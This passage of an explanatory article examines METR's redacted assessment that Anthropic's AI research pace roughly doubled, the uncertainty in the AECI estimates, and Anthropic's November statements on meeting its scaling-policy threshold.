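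Anthropic redacted most of what had persuaded METR, so METR published a table of the important evidence showing which items it could discuss. It also wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive. According to Brinsa, he also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

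### About twice as fast, with a wide margin

METR compared Anthropic's pace since October 2025 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The only large set of numbers METR could publish came from AECI, Anthropic's private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other assumptions about how difficult the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
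| Same analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Judgement of most of METR's team, using all the evidence | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty. It allows for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or the shape of the scale. AECI depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed among a benchmark's tasks. Recent models have gained more ability than their scores suggest if the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than assumed, and less if they are closer together. METR tried other assumptions and found that most fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't narrow the range of 1.1 to 2.9.

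Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's scores in the earlier period may understate how fast it was improving, which would make 1.9 too high. Or rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 is a poor guide to Anthropic.

A slow start would also inflate the ratio, and METR noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. On METR's chart the recent trend is about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier pace of about 15. If Anthropic's normal pace were 18, the ratio would be only 1.6. This matters more for the threshold than for METR's own question, because the RSP's baseline is the fastest pace that Anthropic had sustained without much help from AI, while METR used the average over a fixed period.

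The team's judgement of "about 2" therefore depends heavily on evidence the public can't see. There is some reason to trust it, because it went against earlier expectations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. However, the judgement was not unanimous, and it covers only well-specified tasks, where a program or an answer key can show whether the model succeeded.

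Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduced the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This description omits both the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

### What the unreleased models added

In the spring and summer, the scores of Anthropic's public models fit a one-off jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. METR also had scores for models that Anthropic never released and the dates when most employees got access to them, so it could place released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

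The extra models are useful because they come later. Suppose the trend rose from 15 points a year to 29 in October 2025 and stayed there. By April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the best model would have been 7 points above the old line. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, which a step explains just as well. By October 2026, the best model would be 14 points above the old line if the acceleration lasted, but only about 6 points above it after a step. That 8-point gap is large enough to see despite the errors in individual scores.

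According to Mowshowitz, the unreleased models on METR's chart rule out the reading that progress jumped once at Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at the same pace. The public models alone would still allow that reading. The estimated acceleration also rose, from about 1.7 times in the system card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models to 1.9 times once the recent internal models were included.

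A jump combined with a smaller acceleration is still possible. In dprkay's redrawn chart, the slope after a jump at Mythos is 1.63 times the old one. However, two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, so dprkay suspects that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, the case for a lasting acceleration depends on fewer separate advances than the number of models plotted, and future models could easily change the answer.

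Outsiders can't repeat the test because they don't have the models needed to distinguish a step from an acceleration. Kinniment and colleagues used only public models in METR's capability update, published two weeks later, and those models' time horizons were still doubling at about the earlier pace. This doesn't contradict the finding about Anthropic, which covers one company and includes its internal models, but it does mean that the finding has little public confirmation.

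### How much of the speed-up was due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It believed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%, but said this was a guess. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure.

The interviews give an idea of how AI might help. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the largest cause of the speed-up. METR mostly heard about AI helping people, although staff also described early signs of AI working more independently in parts of model training.

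In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees used emoji to vote on how much the company's best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer in October was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Under the April conversions, a 12-fold gain would make progress between 1.6 and 2.7 times as fast. That range is compatible with METR's estimate, but it is so wide that it would have been compatible with almost any estimate near two.

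Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. She reached a similar productivity figure by working backwards, asking how much AI must help researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Progress comes partly from using more computing power in training and partly from better methods. If AI improves only the methods, they must advance more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, to double the overall pace. Better methods require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour grows, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for uncertainty about that speed-up, Cotra gets four to nine times. She raises the figure to about ten because faster researchers use up the easy ideas sooner.

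The calculation assumes, without proving it, that AI caused the whole doubling and that experimental compute did not grow faster than before. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions that assumption. If AI makes researchers more productive, each can use more computing power for experiments, so Anthropic has a strong reason to supply it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is a separate budget from experimental compute.

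Tadepalli borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that to METR's 80% gives AI a share of about 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. This result depends on compute for experiments having grown in step with AI's help, which Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives. Anthropic might not have bought the extra compute if AI had not made it worth having, so a definition of AI's contribution based on what would have happened without AI could fairly include the gain from that compute too.

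The share matters because the RSP's normal rate is the pace Anthropic would have managed without AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the normal rate is 1.2 times the old pace, and AI has multiplied it by about 1.7. Meeting the threshold with the same 80% share would require an overall pace almost 2.7 times the old one. If AI's share is only 44%, a doubled pace is just 1.3 times the normal rate.

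Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her summary of the policy compares the current pace with the past pace, and on that comparison she is probably right. Comparing the current pace with what it would be without AI sets a higher bar, and on METR's central figures Anthropic fell short of it in October. But the policy also counts progress that Anthropic *expects*, and the company based its own answer on this.

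### Three statements in November

Anthropic filed an amendment to its prospectus on November 2. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amendment added new text on AI safety to the third-quarter accounts. That week, according to Cotra, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on November 5. On November 10, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to state that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

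In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, also from November, Anthropic wrote that this model had not met the threshold. People who read only this card would have formed the opposite impression from people who read only the other document.

Both statements can be true. A system card is about one model, while the determination in the prospectus is about the company, including models it has not finished. Suppose research with Mythos 5.2 goes 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI, and Anthropic expects the next model to raise this to 2.2. Mythos 5.2 would not have doubled the pace of progress, but Anthropic would expect a doubling, which counts under its policy.

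A prospectus also gives a company different incentives from a launch post. Investors can sue if the prospectus leaves out an important risk, so the company has a reason to mention any obligation that might delay its products. Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion to computing power, by Rijo's figures, and a long delay would leave it paying for capacity while earning less from new models. The phrase "may imminently meet" could have been a lawyer's precaution, but the company had little commercial reason to invent the stronger claim that the threshold had been met.

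No regulator checked the determination. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, carries the standard cover notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged the prospectus's "accuracy or adequacy". METR had seen Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, which are the kind of evidence the determination depends on, but the public has not seen them.

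The forecast can be checked later, provided Anthropic keeps the AECI scale comparable. If the company's normal rate is between 15 and 18 points a year, the doubling it expects would mean a gain of 30 to 36 points over the following year. A gain of 15 would show that the forecast was wrong, unless the company had slowed down deliberately.

### What the determination changed

Meeting the threshold triggered the policy's plans for security research and monitored logs, but it did not oblige Anthropic to stop its research. The policy requires Anthropic to delay development only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, and such evidence would have been hard to find in late 2026. OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling much faster since February, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were alternating at the top of the public rankings.

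The determination could matter more for outside scrutiny. The RSP requires an outside review when the public risk report omits important information and a model has crossed the threshold. Some omissions seem likely after the November redactions, but Anthropic has said that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the threshold. On a strict reading, the company could have met the threshold through expected progress without yet being required to have an outside review. The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last, and will show how Anthropic interprets the rule.

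On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, though its policy did not require it to. Pausing releases protects the public from misuse of those models, but it doesn't by itself slow research inside the company, where this kind of acceleration happens. The gap between internal and public models could widen during the pause.

That gap is Brinsa's main concern. If each model helps to build the next, the months between an internal advance and its disclosure are when outsiders could still intervene. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, but wants Congress to see the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal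 to subpoena it.

Under a subpoena, lawmakers or a government testing institute could read the unredacted evidence in confidence, which would meet Anthropic's objection that publication would help its competitors. They would also be the first to check the finding of a doubled pace without needing Anthropic's permission to see the data.
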